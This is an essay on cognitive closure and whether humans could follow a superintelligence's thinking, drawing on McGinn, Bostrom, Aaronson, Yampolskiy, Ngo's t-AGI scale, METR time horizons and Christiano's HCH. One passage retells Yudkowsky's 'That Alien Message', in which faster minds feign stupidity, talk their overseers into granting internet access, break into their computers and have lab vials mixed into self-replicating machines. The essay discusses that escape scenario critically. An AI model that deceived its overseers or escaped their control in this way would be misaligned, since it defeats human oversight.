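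The example works because both creatures can be as precise as they like. If the second could divide its squares only three times, it could never tell some points apart. No one knows which case is more like ours. Vlerick has shown that the mind's structure doesn't by itself imply that some ideas are closed to it, but he accepts that some may be.

### The comparison with animals

People who doubt human reach often begin with other species. Their argument has two premises and a modest conclusion:

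1. Monkeys cannot grasp what an electron is, although electrons exist.
2. Human minds, like monkey minds, are products of evolution that suit some tasks better than others.
3. So there may be things that exist and that humans cannot grasp.

Erhan Demircioglu's *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* (2016) likens this to an argument by the philosopher Thomas Reid. Reid noted that other planets are lit by the sun and have moons, as the Earth does, and concluded that they might have life. Such an argument can make a possibility worth taking seriously, but can't show that it is true.

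The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that humans differ importantly from monkeys, because people can ask how the brain produces consciousness, while no monkey has ever asked what an electron is. Kriegel argues that anyone who understands a question also understands its possible answers, so no problem that people can state has a solution they can't state. Dennett appeals to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. One volume must contain the best account of free will that anyone could give in under five hundred pages of short English sentences. Dennett asks why people who can understand each sentence couldn't understand the whole book.

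Thomas Nagel's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) avoids this objection because it compares humans with other humans. He imagined people whose mental age stays at nine for life. They can talk and ask questions, but Nagel thought there were things they could never conceive of. He then imagined beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above these people's, and suggested that such beings might conceive of things we never could.

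Nagel's opponents hold that whatever exists must be something humans could conceive. They say it makes no sense to speak of something forever inconceivable to us, since even saying that it exists uses our own idea of existence. They think this general idea applies only to the particular kinds of things we can conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, considers Nagel's answer incomplete because it explains, through the case of the nine-year-olds, why people naturally reject the opponents' view but never examines why anyone holds it.

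Edward proposes a different answer, using the example of a child who knows the rules of chess, watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves, and show the moves on the board. The child knows every concept in the explanation but can't follow it, and tests suggest that no amount of teaching will enable the child to understand positions this complicated. Similarly, superior beings could describe something entirely in terms that humans know, and humans might still fail to understand it.

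This is also a good answer to Dennett, because the child understands each sentence of the explanation and still misses the point of the whole. But enough time may overcome this. With enough paper, somebody could write out every reply to every move and let the child check them one by one. The child would have verified that the win exists, though perhaps without seeing why.

Demircioglu defends the comparison with animals. He distinguishes closure caused by an inability to understand questions from closure that has nothing to do with language. Even Dennett accepts that a chimpanzee may easily grasp what a dog or a dolphin cannot. None of these animals can put a question into words, so language doesn't explain why one grasps more than another. If minds can differ in this way for reasons other than language, then having language doesn't guarantee that humans can grasp everything. Demircioglu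 adds that even if Kriegel is right about the questions people can state, human closure would still be possible. Kriegel himself writes that nobody can presume that an evolved mind is immune to every kind of permanent ignorance.

So the comparison is still a reason to think closure is possible, but it doesn't show how much humans might be missing, and we can't use it to identify any idea that is closed to them. McGinn tried to identify one.

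### McGinn's argument about consciousness

Brain activity causes conscious experience, but nobody can explain how a mass of cells, none of which feels anything, produces the experience of seeing yellow. McGinn believed there is nothing miraculous about it. He held that the brain must have some natural property, which he called P, that explains consciousness. He then argued that humans can never form a concept of P:

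1. People could reach P only by examining their own experience or by studying the brain.
2. Examining experience reveals what pain or yellow is like, but not how it depends on the brain.
3. Observing the brain reveals only things laid out in space, and no such thing would make it intelligible that the brain is conscious.
4. Theories that explain what people observe in the brain need only physical concepts, so they will never introduce P.
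5. So P is closed to humans.

The fourth step rules out the method scientists used to discover most invisible things. People arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining something like an ordinary object, only much smaller. McGinn thought that extending what we see in the brain this way would only give us more of the same sort of thing, and that even bolder theories would add only what we needed to explain the physical observations.

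He added an argument about bats, which find their way by echoes. Humans can't conceive of what that is like for a bat, just as a person blind from birth can't conceive of seeing red. But a complete theory of how brains produce experience would also explain the bat's experience, and nobody could understand that part of the theory without a concept of what it explains. So humans couldn't solve the problem for bats, even if they solved it for themselves.

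McGinn's argument is weakest where it treats the two sources of evidence separately. Researchers can scan someone's brain while she reports what she is experiencing, then look for a theory that explains the scans and the reports together. Their data are no longer purely physical, so McGinn's reason for thinking that P would never come up doesn't apply. He could reply that they would find only correlations, such as a pattern of activity that always accompanies pain, without learning why they hold. That may be so, but he would need a further argument to show that no theory could do better.

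McGinn later extended his list of closed problems to include the self, meaning, free will and knowledge itself. In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) he suggested that people can understand a thing only by breaking it into elements and finding rules for how they combine, as grammar combines words into sentences. Consciousness doesn't seem to be built out of parts like this. Vlerick objects that sciences based on statistics, such as epidemiology, don't fit the pattern, yet people understand them. McGinn had also changed his mind about free will. In 1989 he said that no unknowable property reconciles it with the laws of nature, and that the concept was incoherent. He is the leading theorist of closure, so his change of mind suggests that being deeply puzzled by a problem is a poor guide to whether it is closed.

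McGinn hasn't changed his mind about consciousness. According to Closer To Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery Mysterianism*, a summary he verified in June 2026, he thinks the link between mind and brain is real but forever beyond human understanding.

### Having a theory and making sense of it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two meanings of "understand". Someone has representational access to a part of the world if she has, or could work out, a correct theory of it. She has an intuitive grasp of a theory if it makes sense to her. McGinn concludes that humans can never have a correct theory of consciousness, but Vlerick and Boudry say his evidence supports only the claim that such a theory would never make sense to them. McGinn describes a spinning head and bizarre ideas looming, and says almost nothing about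 neuroscientists' findings.

People can have an intuitive grasp without representational access. For centuries astronomers understood Ptolemy's system, in which the sun goes round the Earth, but the system was wrong. Vlerick and Boudry think people can also have representational access without an intuitive grasp, and that quantum mechanics is a likely case. There, a particle can be in a superposition, a state often described as being in two places at once.

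In some experiments, a photon, a single particle of light, has two possible routes to a detector. Quantum mechanics assigns each route a number called an amplitude, and the chance that the photon arrives is the square of the sum of the amplitudes for the open routes. If the amplitudes are 1/2 and −1/2 and one route is blocked, the photon reaches the detector a quarter of the time. If both routes are open, the amplitudes add up to zero and it never arrives, so opening the second route stops the photon from reaching the detector. Students learn to do this calculation quickly, and experiments agree with it, but hardly anyone can picture what the photon is doing.

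Vlerick and Boudry conclude that if quantum theory is correct, humans have access to the facts it describes, even if nobody can ever make sense of superposition. The same could be true of consciousness. Scientists might find and confirm the right theory, yet everyone might still find consciousness as mysterious as before.

The charge is only partly fair to McGinn. He did rely on intuition when he invited readers to try to imagine something visible in the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicted that they would fail. But his claim that theories of the brain will never introduce P is about which concepts scientists can form, not how they feel. Vlerick and Boudry also say that he overlooked the possibility of having the right theory without grasping it. But he discussed a version of this possibility in 1989, in which people already have the explanation and fail to recognise it because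 they know the brain through the senses and their experiences through introspection. He replied that people can find a connection intelligible even when they know its two sides in different ways. His reply rules out one reason why a correct theory might seem baffling, but there could be others.

The history of physics supports the distinction, though Chomsky draws a more pessimistic lesson from it. Early modern scientists thought they understood something only if they could explain it as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself thought absurd. Chomsky argues that scientists never overcame this difficulty. They settled for making theories about the world intelligible instead of the world itself, he says, and later generations forgot that anything was missing. Vlerick and Boudry would count the same episode as a success. They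 quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who observed that people once found it as hard to accept that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space, as they now find it to accept quantum mechanics.

The philosopher Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu (2020), in *McGinn'in Bilişsel Kapalılık Tezinin Bir Değerlendirmesi*, replies that a theory nobody grasps doesn't give anyone access to anything. Owning an encyclopedia that explains relativity isn't the same as understanding relativity, and a seven-year-old who has just learned to read doesn't understand Newton's physics after reading it aloud. If representational access means having a correct and coherent set of statements, the child has it, and McGinn never meant to deny that humans could have that much. If it means more, Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu argues, the child must lack something internal, namely a grasp of how the statements support and explain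 one another. She concludes that when humans can't grasp a theory, they are cognitively closed to it after all.

Arıkan Sandıkçıoğlu is right about the child, but a physicist who uses quantum mechanics knows how the parts of the theory fit together and can apply it to new cases. The physicist lacks only a picture of what is going on, or the feeling that it had to be so. Her argument shows that people need to see how a theory's statements connect. It doesn't show that they also need the feeling, though she treats the two as parts of the same achievement.

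This means that a defender of closure, in the sense that matters here, has to show that humans could never state a certain theory, or that they could only ever recite it like the child. The claim that some truths will always seem strange to humans is easy to believe, and quantum mechanics may already be an example, but it is compatible with humans being able to find, test and use every true theory.

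### Aids to thought

Vlerick also argues against inferring closure from the structure of the brain. McGinn once compared philosophy to flying, which he said humans shouldn't attempt because their bodies aren't made for it. Vlerick replies that humans do fly, in aeroplanes. He thinks we can no more infer the limits of knowledge from the limits of the bare brain than we can infer what a crane can lift from its operator's muscles.

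Some of these aids, such as writing, make up for a poor memory. Others let people detect things their senses miss. A colour-blind man can learn which objects are red by asking his wife, and a chemist can detect acid by watching litmus paper turn red. Mathematics goes further, because it can change the way people reason. Immanuel Kant argued that humans could conceive of space and time only as separate and absolute. Einstein rejected this view with the help of mathematics and earlier scientists' work. Vlerick thinks humans can understand relativity with these aids but might be unable to without them.

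In *The end of science?* (2020), Vlerick and Boudry developed this idea with the physicist Taner Edis. They count metaphors and analogies among the aids. These help people grasp seemingly senseless theories by relating them to something familiar. A student who can't imagine an electric current may manage if she thinks of water in a pipe, with voltage as the pressure. Since people can combine such aids without end, the three authors say that anyone who calls something a mystery should have to show that no possible combination would bring humans closer to solving it.

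Nobody could meet that demand without knowing every tool that people might ever invent. But endless combination doesn't mean that people can reach everything. Someone who starts with the even numbers and keeps adding them together will never produce an odd one. Defenders of human reach must therefore also give some reason to think that the available aids aren't restricted in this way. The colour-blind man shows how a restriction might remain. He can sort red objects from green ones as accurately as anyone, but he doesn't know what red looks like, and Vlerick agrees that he hasn't acquired the concept.

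### What more time could change

If humans are closed to an idea, more time and more people won't help them understand it, because each new person forms concepts in the same ways as everyone before. McGinn thought that even greater intelligence wouldn't help us understand consciousness. He wrote that however large our descendants' brains become, they will not solve the problem as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection.

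Time matters more if the limits are less absolute. Boudry and Vlerick (2018), in *The end of inquiry?*, ask whether science would end by hitting a brick wall or slowly sinking into a swamp, where no discovery is impossible but each is harder than the last. If the first discovery took a year and each later one took twice as long as the one before, humanity would make ten in about a thousand years but would need more than a billion years to make thirty. No human would ever see the thirtieth, even though it would be within human reach in principle.

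People working on a problem can't easily tell whether it is closed to human minds or just unsolved so far, or whether they are about to succeed. McGinn conceded that long failure only suggests a problem is closed, since the next Einstein might solve it. Closure would explain why philosophers have made so little progress on consciousness, but so would the fact that neuroscience is young.

A superintelligence might not do any better. McGinn distinguished relative closure, where some possible mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where none could. Arithmetic is only relatively closed, because humans can do it even though armadillos can't. He thought a mind might avoid the human difficulty in explaining consciousness if it could think about brains and experiences as we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. A machine that learned about the brain from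 scans and about experience from people's reports would not meet that condition, however fast it was.

McGinn left open whether the problem of consciousness is absolutely closed, meaning that no mind could understand the solution, and said he would not be surprised if it were. If it is, his best example would not count against the given-time claim, which covers only ideas that some mind can understand.

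## The view that a stronger mind would leave humans behind in practice

Most people who expect machines to leave humans behind claim only that humans wouldn't keep up, not that some ideas are beyond human understanding. They think it would make no practical difference whether people could have caught up eventually.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answered the argument from universal computers with the example of an ant. Given billions of years and galaxies of notebooks, an ant could perhaps understand human civilisation, but no such ant has ever existed, and real ants, like people, die of old age first.

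### Speed, numbers and quality

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a person's brain, running on fast hardware. In a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom wrote that an emulation ten thousand times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. One that was a million times faster could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. Bostrom imagined the slower of these emulations watching a friend drop a teacup, with several hours to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap before it landed. (That is a little generous. A cup falls a metre in just under half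 a second, which would feel like about 75 minutes.)

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any group that exists today. Companies are a weak version. They can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because people can divide the work. But as *Are corporations superintelligent* points out, no number of employees will write an operating system in one minute. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* gives a smaller example. A person working ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner.

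A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* recounts two of the comparisons Bostrom used to explain this. Animals can't match human thinking even with intensive training, and some people with a specific impairment remain worse at one kind of task however much chance they have to learn it.

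Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence would be best at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others. A fast mind, for instance, could spend its extra time designing a better one. Neither greater speed nor greater numbers would give a machine ideas that humans cannot grasp, so the claim that a stronger mind would leave humans behind could depend on such ideas only if that mind were better in quality.

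### Whether quality is only a saving of time

Even if a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, a quality superintelligence would not be quite the same as a very fast human, because it could use better methods. Suppose two clerks are looking for duplicate names in a list. The first compares every name with every other name. The second sorts the list alphabetically and then looks for neighbours that match. On a list of 1,000 names, the first clerk makes about 500,000 comparisons and the second about 11,000, so the first would have to work some 45 times faster to keep up. On a list of a million names, she would have to work about 24,000 times faster. The gap widens as the list grows, so no fixed increase in speed makes up for her worse method.

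However, her colleague can explain alphabetical sorting in a minute, and then the two are equally good. A better method saves time, though how much depends on the problem, and anyone who can learn the method can save that time too. Quality would be more than a saving of time only if a mind used methods that humans could not learn however long they studied, and in that case the given-time claim would be false. Bostrom's trained animals are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but they do not show that such methods exist.

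### How much slower is too slow

Aaronson's conjecture that humans could understand any AI if it ran k times slower puts no limit on k, so its practical meaning depends on how large k is. The table shows how long humans would take to follow a machine's thinking at different values of k.

| Slowdown factor (k) | To follow one second | To follow one day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | under 2 minutes | about 3 months |
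| 10,000 | nearly 3 hours | 27 years |
| 1 million | 12 days | 2,700 years |
| 1 billion | 32 years | 2.7 million years |
| 10²⁰ | 3 trillion years | 270 quadrillion years |

These figures assume that people never sleep. A day of the machine's thought at k = 10,000 comes to 240,000 hours of human work, or 120 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. In a forty-year career, that person could follow eight hours of the machine's thinking at k = 10,000 and less than five minutes at k = 1 million. For a single person, "given enough time" stops being useful somewhere between k = 1,000 and k = 10,000.

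A civilisation can go further, because each generation can take over from the one before. At k = 1 million, it would need about 2,700 years to follow one day of the stronger mind's thinking, which is conceivable if some institution kept the project going. At k = 1 billion, it would need about nine times as long as our species has existed. At k = 10²⁰, people could follow less than a thousandth of a second of that thinking in the billion years or so before the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable.

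All of this assumes that people retrace the machine's thinking step by step. They could go much faster if the machine explained its results. Arnold's pupils followed a proof more than four hundred times faster than mathematicians had found one. If that ratio held generally, people could learn what a machine found in a day in 25 days at k = 10,000, and in about seven years at k = 1 million. One example can't establish such a ratio, but it shows that people may be able to learn any particular result even when k is very large. The community would still fall behind. At k = 10,000, it could learn only one twenty-fifth of the machine's results and would have to decide which ones to skip.

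Nobody knows what k would be for a real superintelligence. Bostrom noted that electronic components can work about ten million times faster than neurons, but a mind built from faster parts might need more steps to reach each conclusion.

### The slow side of a conversation

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* puts humans in the position of the faster mind. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The changes seem synchronised only from the Earth. People treat them as a string of binary digits, and within hours they notice that each run of 16,384 digits resembles the one before it, like neighbouring rows of a picture. The flickering stops after a month and a half and about four million digits.

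Almost every scientist works on the message for years, and two theories survive. Either the picture shows objects in a space with five dimensions, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by simple rules. To guard against theories that merely fit the existing data, researchers show bright students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and test how well the students' models predict the rest. Ten years later a second picture arrives. It looks like the same objects after they have moved slightly, which rules out the automaton theories. The third picture, after another ten years, shows how the movement changes and forces a major revision of the physics. By the fifth picture, people can predict almost exactly what they will see.

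Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He accepted that a single bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining hypotheses. But a few million bits, if none were redundant, could single out one hypothesis even if the number of hypotheses were over a million digits long. Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame of a falling apple. It couldn't have confirmed the theory from those frames, because Einstein's and Newton's predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion, far too little for a webcam to detect.

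The story then continues for half a billion years. After millennia of pictures, people realise that the creatures in them are using tentacles to teach humanity the word for "rock". The senders seem to be simulating our universe on a computer, and they aren't very bright. Humanity decides to seem stupid too. Most people go into frozen storage while a crew of nine geniuses, replaced each generation, runs the Earth. A million years pass before the aliens explain how to reply. The humans gradually learn the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and then break into their computers. They spend about a century working out how the alien equivalent of proteins folds, and send instructions to alien laboratories. Finally they pay somebody to mix together some vials that arrive by mail. The mixture builds tiny machines, which build better ones, and humanity can at last act at a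 reasonable speed in the aliens' world. By then, three days have passed for the aliens since they began talking to us.

If an alien day is as long as ours, the humans think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, and the humans' ten years between pictures take about five thousandths of a second of alien time. The story supports a version of the given-time claim, because a community with enough time works out the physics of a universe unlike its own from a handful of pictures. No part of the humans' plan is beyond the aliens in principle, and they could presumably have followed it after a few centuries of lessons. They are helpless because they have only three days and don't know that anything is happening.

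The plan also relies on facts the aliens don't have. Humans learn more from a few alien physics papers than the aliens did, and whoever mixes the vials doesn't know what the mixture will do. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of an air conditioner, whose design people in the eleventh century would not have understood. A defender who watched every step of the plan could still fail to see its purpose until it had worked.

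The story is limited evidence because Yudkowsky decided how it would end. He gave the aliens laboratories that make proteins to order and a physics that the humans could work out from a few pictures. Another author could have made the humans' first guess about alien biology wrong and had them wait a very long time for the result of each experiment.

### Yampolskiy's argument from incomprehensibility

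The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that advanced AIs would make some decisions that nobody could explain in a way that was both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is a program that approves loans using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and their weights would not help anyone understand the decision, while giving only the two most important facts would leave out 98 others that might have changed it.

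He supported this with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight without giving two of them the same code. The same is true for strings of any length. Likewise, a decision might depend on so many unrelated details that no shorter account could capture them all.

Yampolskiy noted that another AI would face the same problem, which weakens the argument as a claim about human limits. If a decision has no explanation shorter than the whole calculation, a better mind doesn't have a short explanation that humans are missing. Complete accuracy is also a much higher standard than people usually set for understanding. A doctor, for example, can understand why smoking causes cancer without tracing every molecule of smoke.

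Yampolskiy's more relevant argument starts from differences in human ability. He points out that universities expect higher test scores from students of more demanding subjects, and that adults tell small children simplified stories about where babies come from. He thinks the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human might be larger still. He predicts that humans could never understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But the lack of such scores is partly a result of how the scale works. IQ tests rank people against one another, and on the usual scale only about one person in 10²³ would score 250, so no one would reach it even if there were no barrier to human understanding.

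Yampolskiy also argued that humans are, in practice, like finite automata, which Aaronson had placed below both humans and AIs. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory. A machine that held a trillion would seem to them to have no limit, and they would fail to follow some of its explanations. He conceded that humans and superintelligences belong to the same class "theoretically, given infinite time", so his argument from memory supports only the claim that a stronger mind would leave humans behind in practice. He and Aaronson mainly disagree about how much time is worth considering.

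Human experts can already make good decisions before they can explain them. Sotala takes an example from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant fighting what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire felt that something was wrong and ordered his crew out. Moments later the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in a basement he didn't know about. At first he credited extrasensory perception, but in a later interview he worked out that the room had been too hot and too quiet, and that water had had too little effect. Anyone could follow this explanation, but the crew would have died if they had waited for it.

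### What would slow a fast mind down

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that superintelligence is a real possibility. In an exchange with Aaronson, he compared it to "superpower", arguing that no single physical quality produces X-ray vision, flight and great strength, even though people can imagine a being with all three. Engineers built separate machines that fly and see X-rays, each with its own technology. Pinker accepts that general intelligence is a useful measure of differences among people, but he thinks extending it far beyond the human range makes no more sense than imagining a super-athlete by extrapolating from pentathlon scores. He added that years of enormous investment had not solved even a single task such as driving, and that nobody built the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s.

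Aaronson answered Pinker by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a single device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably call this an absurd bundle of unrelated powers. He would be right to warn engineers that each task would be hard, but wrong to conclude that computers were impossible. Much of the claim that machines would outrun people also survives Pinker's objection. If intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, machines might outrun people in some fields and not in others, and being outrun in only a few important fields could still be serious.

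Other sceptics accept that a machine might think very fast but expect the world to limit what it can do. Sotala summarises an argument that some things are too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. In weather forecasting, for example, small measurement errors grow over time. If errors doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would let forecasters look only 20 days further ahead, and a million times more precise only 40 days. Sotala accepts that the limits are real but replies that humans may be nowhere near them.

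Experiments are another source of delay. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, eight of them spent thinking and two waiting for results. A mind ten thousand times faster would do the thinking in about seven hours, but if it needed the same experiments, it would still wait two years for results and finish only five times as fast as the humans. A better mind might choose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, and then it would finish ten times as fast. Learning through practice is limited in a similar way, because extra time to think doesn't replace feedback. Research that Sotala reviews found that people become skilled in jobs with quick, clear feedback, such as weather forecasting, and often don't in jobs without it, such as picking stocks.

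Experiments can also get harder as a field advances. A physicist commenting on *Superintelligence 5* recalled that the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, were simple enough for many laboratories to do. Later ones required a perfectly smooth stack of several materials with wires in exact positions. If this happens in most fields, a machine would make discoveries more slowly over time, and people would have longer to absorb each one. But harder experiments would do little to slow a machine in mathematics or software, where most of the work needs no laboratory.

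Some problems are hard because they require a lot of computation. Suppose adding one item to a problem doubles the work, as it does in some searches for an exact answer. A mind a million times faster than a human could then handle only about twenty more items in the same time, since doubling twenty times multiplies the work by about a million. Likewise, a human community that worked for a million years instead of one could handle only about twenty more items.

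The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning against the idea that AIs could rapidly improve themselves. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design one only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could do better just by copying itself.

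Gwern answered more generally that theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which people rarely need. Deutsch's example of a problem too big for the human brain was finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Computers have found the exact shortest route for one list of 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05% of the shortest possible for another of about 1.9 million. A slightly better route can also be worth a lot to a delivery company with thin profits. Small advantages also add up, so a player who wins 94% of single games wins about 99.8% of five-game matches.

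He ended with a parable about two worms in a manure heap who discuss whether a much more intelligent creature could exist. The sceptical worm argues that extra neurons would bring little benefit because mazes become exponentially harder as they grow. It adds that worms could compute anything such a creature could. A week later somebody sells the farm, and a steamroller flattens the heap to make way for houses. The parable shows that being able to compute the same things with unlimited time didn't protect the worms, though it doesn't show that humans are in their position.

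### Measuring a machine against people with time

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes grading AI systems by how long people would need to match them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. Ngo calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most intellectual tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at exams and most office tasks, and a one-month AGI at writing an operating system or making scientific discoveries.

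Ngo then added the number of people to the comparison. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans who work together for time t, and Ngo usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year. The given-time claim leaves both n and t open. Its defenders expect that people could come to understand anything the machine produced if n and t were large enough, while supporters of the outrunning claim expect the time needed to be longer than people will have.

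Ngo stopped at a year because he thinks people can almost always break longer projects, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into shorter tasks. A commenter objected that learning higher mathematics or surgery takes more than a year and is harder to break up. Another commenter described helping to design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After a month or two of work, he could answer questions about it in a second because he had built concepts that fitted the device. Measuring tasks only by their length ignores how much learning they involve, since a month of copying text and a month of forming new concepts would both count as one-month tasks.

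The best-known measurements of this type come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. Ngo's standard for superintelligence is about a trillion times longer than 16 hours, since eight billion people working 2,000 hours each would put in 16 trillion hours.

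Using longer tasks won't settle whether some problems are beyond any group of humans. METR measures a task by the time people need to finish it, so a task that no group of humans could ever finish has no length, and an AI could complete it without raising its time horizon. Ngo's scale would at least show that the AI had outperformed everyone alive working for a year, but not whether the humans needed ten more years or would never have succeeded.

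## Whether an organised group can understand what no member does

Ngo's largest group has eight billion members, each of whom knows only a small part of what the others know. If understanding an idea requires one member to grasp all of it, the group can understand no more than its best member can, though the others can help her by finding facts, checking steps and teaching.

Even if each member understands a different part, someone still has to see how the parts fit together. Suppose a mathematician sees that a theorem would follow from three simpler results, called lemmas, and gives each to a colleague to prove. When they succeed, she knows that the theorem is true and why it follows from the lemmas, but she can't explain why the lemmas hold. Each colleague can explain one lemma but may not know what it was for. None of the four knows the whole proof, but together they can answer any question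 about it.

The loosest standard requires only that the members carry out steps that together produce the right answers. A group with enough paper can always meet this standard, since even the man in the Chinese room and the immortal dog could be members. It is harder to say how many ideas a group could divide as the mathematicians divided the theorem, with every member understanding her own part.

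### A tree of people

In January 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an imaginary group that takes this division as far as it can go. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he could consult such a machine. Asking it a question is therefore like asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes it as a massive tree of humans who consult each other to answer questions. Christiano wanted to define precisely what a person would conclude after thinking about a question for as long and as carefully as possible.

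People routinely divide problems into parts. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022) gives the example of a person who wants to cook dinner, and who chooses a recipe, gets the ingredients and then prepares the food. In HCH, though, each copy of Hugh sees only the question he is asked.

Suppose the question is whether a driver can get from town A to town F on at most three roads. None of the copies has a map. Each can only look up which towns are one road away from a given town. (*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) uses a similar problem, in which people build up the distance between two points from questions about a point's neighbours.) The copies might proceed like this:

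1. The first Hugh looks up A and finds roads to B and C. He asks one copy whether F is within two roads of B, and another whether F is within two roads of C.
2. The copy with B finds that its only other road leads to D. He asks a third copy whether F is one road from D, hears that it isn't, and answers no.
3. The copy with C finds a road to E. He asks a fourth copy whether F is one road from E, hears that it is, and answers yes.
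4. The first Hugh has one no and one yes, so he answers yes.

The group has found a route although nobody has seen the map. The number of roads falls by one each time a copy passes the question on, so the process must end. If every copy passed the question on unchanged, the chain would never end and nobody would do any work.

If people split a problem into q parts, split each part into q more, and continue for d levels, they end up with qᵈ questions at the bottom, a number that grows quickly with d. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) formally defines such problems, and its definition also requires a rule that turns correct answers to the parts into a correct answer to the whole. Without a way to combine the answers, a group that has split a problem hasn't solved it.

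The LessWrong user cousin_it asked what the hardest problem was that a ten-level tree of people could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people and would do about three million years of work in total. Christiano, writing as paulfchristiano, guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, but added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was unsure, because one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

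Christiano assumed in his guess that people could also use pointers, which let them refer to a piece of work without reading it, as a catalogue number refers to a book. That goes beyond the weak form of HCH, in which people exchange only questions and answers. If a thousand branches of a weak tree need the same lemma, a thousand people have to prove it separately. In the strong form, people can also message one another and read and write to a shared memory, so one person can prove the lemma and store it for the rest.

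A group can work on a problem for longer than any one member has, even if its members don't share a memory. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that studies how to divide up reasoning, describes a sequence of people who each receive the problem and the previous person's notes. The method works as long as each person can read the notes and write new ones in the time available.

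The strong form can also run any program by using the shared memory as a Turing machine's tape. But members who only did that might understand no more than the man in the Chinese room.

### Learning algebra in a day

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether a group could understand advanced ideas if each member had very little time. Christiano had earlier described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

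Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a group couldn't do. Yudkowsky imagined copies of a smart person who starts the day knowing only concrete arithmetic and can understand algebra by the evening, when his time runs out. He asked how any number of these copies would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks.

To train a network, engineers adjust many numbers until it makes few errors, which is like walking downhill in fog. The slope under a walker's feet shows which way is down, and the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes, helps show how far to go. If the error is 3x² and the walker stands at x = 2, the slope is 12 and the curvature is 6. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives a step of 2, which takes her to the bottom. A network with a million adjustable numbers has a table of curvatures, called the Hessian, with a trillion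 entries, which is too many to be practical. Hessian-free optimization computes how the slope changes along one direction at a time and combines several of these results into a good step, without ever writing out the table.

Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, which he admitted was already out of date, because it has no everyday counterpart. Curvature has one because it is the same kind of quantity as acceleration, which anyone who has sat in a car has felt. He knew of no metaphor that would explain Hessian-free optimization to people without calculus well enough for them to use it in a design. Even if one existed, he thought they would be very unlikely to come up with it themselves. He could see the group succeeding only by operating a Turing machine that ran a more capable mind, with each member in the position of the immortal dog.

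He was even more doubtful about less able people, and wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel. Yet he believed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do nice things, so he was objecting to the short lives, not claiming that organised groups of humans can't get far.

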